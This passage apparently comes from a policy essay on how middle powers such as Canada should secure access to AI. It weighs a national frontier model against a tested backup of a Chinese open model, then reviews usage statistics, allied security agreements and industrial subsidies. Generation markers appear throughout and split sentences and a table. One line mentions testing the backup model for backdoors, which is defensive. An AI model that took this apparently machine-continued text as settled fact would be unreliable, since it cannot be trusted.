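Canada could build a frontier model, but C$2 billion is less than Anthropic spent on computing for research in two months of early 2026. Developing every component at home is also slow, while reusing foreign ones undermines the purpose of a national model. In January, South Korea's government dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, from its national model project for using components from Alibaba's Qwen.

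A backup is much cheaper. Sixteen advanced chips could run a copy of Kimi K3 for a modest number of users. At $40,000 a chip, the chips for 100 copies would cost $64 million, less than 5% of Canada's computing budget. Electricity and staff would be extra. Canada would have to test the Chinese model for backdoors and restrict what it could access, but no foreign government could switch it off.

Shamir suggests that countries without frontier models bargain together. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, South Korea makes memory, and Britain has expert testers. Hosting data centres would add to their influence, because American developers are short of computing power. A reader commenting on the essay raises a good objection, which is that Washington's order bound Anthropic as a company, wherever its servers were. Hosting would make a cut-off more damaging to the developer, but the government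 could still order one.

Canada seems better off buying American models, keeping a tested backup and sharing the work of testing with allies than trying to match OpenAI. It would still depend on American companies for the best models, but it could use the backup if it lost access to them.

### Who uses which models?

Chinese models lead in downloads and American ones in most measures of paid use.

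| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, year to August 2026 | 41% were of Chinese models, more than American ones | Closed models, and how much anyone used each copy |
| OpenRouter tokens, June 2026 | 33% went to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies that buy directly from a developer or cloud provider |
| American businesses' spending, July 2026 | 6.1% of those buying AI paid for platforms that host open models, up from 4.5% in January | Free use, and which country's models they ran |
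| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | 93% went to American services | Use inside other software |

The spending figures come from the payments company Ramp, and Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate what American businesses buy.

Download counts are especially easy to misread. A programmer whose automated test fetches a small model 1,000 times a day adds 30,000 downloads in a month, while a hospital group that downloads a model once to serve 50,000 staff adds only one. Just Security, which cites the 41% figure, acknowledges that downloads don't translate directly into products or revenue. They are better evidence of what developers experiment with and build on, which may matter later.

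Microsoft, which sells American models, estimated that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as elsewhere in the second half of 2025. Price and free access matter more there, and an American package designed for ministries and large companies may not reach DeepSeek's users.

### Cooperation on security

Allies have cooperated more successfully on security than on industry, perhaps because security cooperation costs less and does not threaten any company's sales. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries endorsed British and American guidelines for developing AI securely. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes jointly issued a warning about Kimi K3. Such guidelines and warnings do not bind companies, but a small country can use them without paying for its own laboratory.

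Supply-chain agreements are more ambitious. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India, aims to secure the production of chips and other components. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade with allies in AI-related materials, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

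These agreements did not protect allies from the US export order in June. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that about 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using the earlier Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. The order still made no exception for allied governments. The agreements could be modestly extended to promise allies notice of restrictions and continued access for agreed defensive work, which would help them more than another statement of shared values.

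### Do subsidies go to the right companies?

Economists have long objected that officials running programmes like these tend to favour large companies that need little help, and that governments pay for the same thing several times.

The first objection applies to the American programme. Just 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 chosen groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). There is also good evidence from an older programme of British investment subsidies. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) found that the subsidies raised employment at small manufacturers, while large ones took the money without expanding.

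Europe hopes €10 billion of public money will attract €20 billion of private investment, but some of the planned capacity might have been built without public support. If companies would have built €15 billion of the planned €30 billion anyway, the public money would add only €15 billion of capacity.

Duplication is partly political, because every region wants a gigafactory. An informal call for them drew 77 proposals for 60 sites (The Good Lobby, 2026). Seven sites can serve many researchers, but they are worse than one large site for training a single leading model. Some duplication is useful, since nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. South Korea's project handles this better than most, because the government started with five teams and scheduled regular evaluations at which it could stop funding the weaker ones.

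Supporters reply that new suppliers need customers before they can become efficient. That is a fair argument for buying from a young company for a limited time, but a weak one for helping Microsoft find customers abroad.
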